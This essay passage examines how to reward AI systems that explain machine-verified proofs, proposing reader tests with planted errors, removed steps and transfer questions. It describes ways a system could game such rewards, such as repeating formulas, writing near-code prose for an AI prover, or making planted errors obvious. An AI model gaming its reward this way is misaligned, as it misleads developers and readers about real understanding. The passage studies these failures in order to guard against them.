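Suppose a developer wants to train a system to explain verified proofs. The kernel has already checked that the proofs are correct, so the reward has to measure something else. The simplest method is to ask readers how well they feel they understood the proof. But readers can't easily tell when an explanation skips the hard part, and the smoothest explanation may be the one that skips it. The alternative is to measure what readers can do after reading.

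Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 prover–verifier experiments are encouraging for the second method because they suggest that training with AI readers can produce text that helps human readers, at least for grade-school mathematics. But the people in those experiments had to decide whether a solution was right. Readers of a verified proof already know that it is right, so a developer would learn nothing from giving them the same test.

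Planting errors makes the test useful again. A tester takes passages from the proof, changes some of them so that they no longer work, and asks readers of the explanation to identify the faulty ones. A reader who calls everything faulty will catch every error, so the score should subtract false alarms:

score = share of faulty passages flagged − share of sound passages flagged

Here is an invented example with ten faulty and ten sound passages:

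| | Average rating of own understanding | Faulty passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth guide | 9 out of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.1 |
| Demanding guide | 6 out of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.6 |

If these two guides form a GRPO group, a reward based on ratings gives the smooth guide an advantage of +1 and the demanding one −1. A reward based on test scores reverses the signs. Running this experiment with real guides and randomly assigned readers would show how far readers' sense of understanding differs from their test scores. If a new style of guide raised readers' ratings but not their test scores, it would be persuading them that they understood.

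A system could also learn to raise the test score without explaining anything. For example, it could repeat every formula three times, so that readers catch a planted change just by comparing symbols. Testers could respond by planting errors in ideas instead of symbols, such as applying a theorem where one of its assumptions fails. Someone other than the system should choose the errors, because the system would score higher by making them obvious.

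Another test removes a step and asks the reader to reconstruct it. This is closer to what mathematicians mean by understanding, but the result depends heavily on which steps the tester removes. If a proof has 1,000 steps, ten of them hard, and the tester picks at random, a guide that explains every routine step and none of the hard ones can still score 99%. The early guides to the Riemann Hypothesis proof show that such gaps can easily arise even when nothing rewards them. The tester could weight each step by how much computing a prover needs to fill it in without the guide, so that hard steps count for more.

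A guide could also state every step so that readers can memorize and copy it. Memorizing is less useful if the tester asks about a changed problem. For the sum from 1 to n, the tester could ask whether the same method works for squares. A reader who had learned the actual argument would say yes, while one who had read the pairing story would probably say no. A kernel could confirm some of the answers, but a person would have to write the questions, and a system that could predict them would write its guides to fit them.

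These tests are slow. Readers can give a rating in seconds, while Weinreich notes that explaining an entire paper to a sceptical audience can take a graduate course. He proposes that journals let any mathematician who demonstrates authoritative understanding of a paper become a co-owner of its ideas, even after publication. That could work for professional credit, where a slow examination is acceptable, but a training run might need thousands of results a day.

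Developers would therefore probably use AI readers for most of the training. They could remove 40 steps from a formal proof and give the guide to a small prover. If the prover filled in 26 gaps with the guide and 12 without it, the guide's score would be 14/40, or 0.35. The kernel would check every reconstructed step, so praise and confident prose wouldn't affect the reward. But the system might learn to write something close to Lean code in English words, which would help the prover but be useless to people. Developers would need to test the guides on human readers regularly, and stop relying on the prover's score if the human scores stopped rising with it.

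Human tests have a similar weakness if readers can use AI because, like the novice in Weinreich's chess example, they can relay the questions to a model. Evidence from outside training is uncertain in the same way. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom Math said that it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, the extension takes three results as axioms, and someone still had to check that these match the published theorems. If the extension holds up, it will be good evidence that a person or an AI had learned the method well enough to use it again, but it doesn't show that any person understood why the method works.
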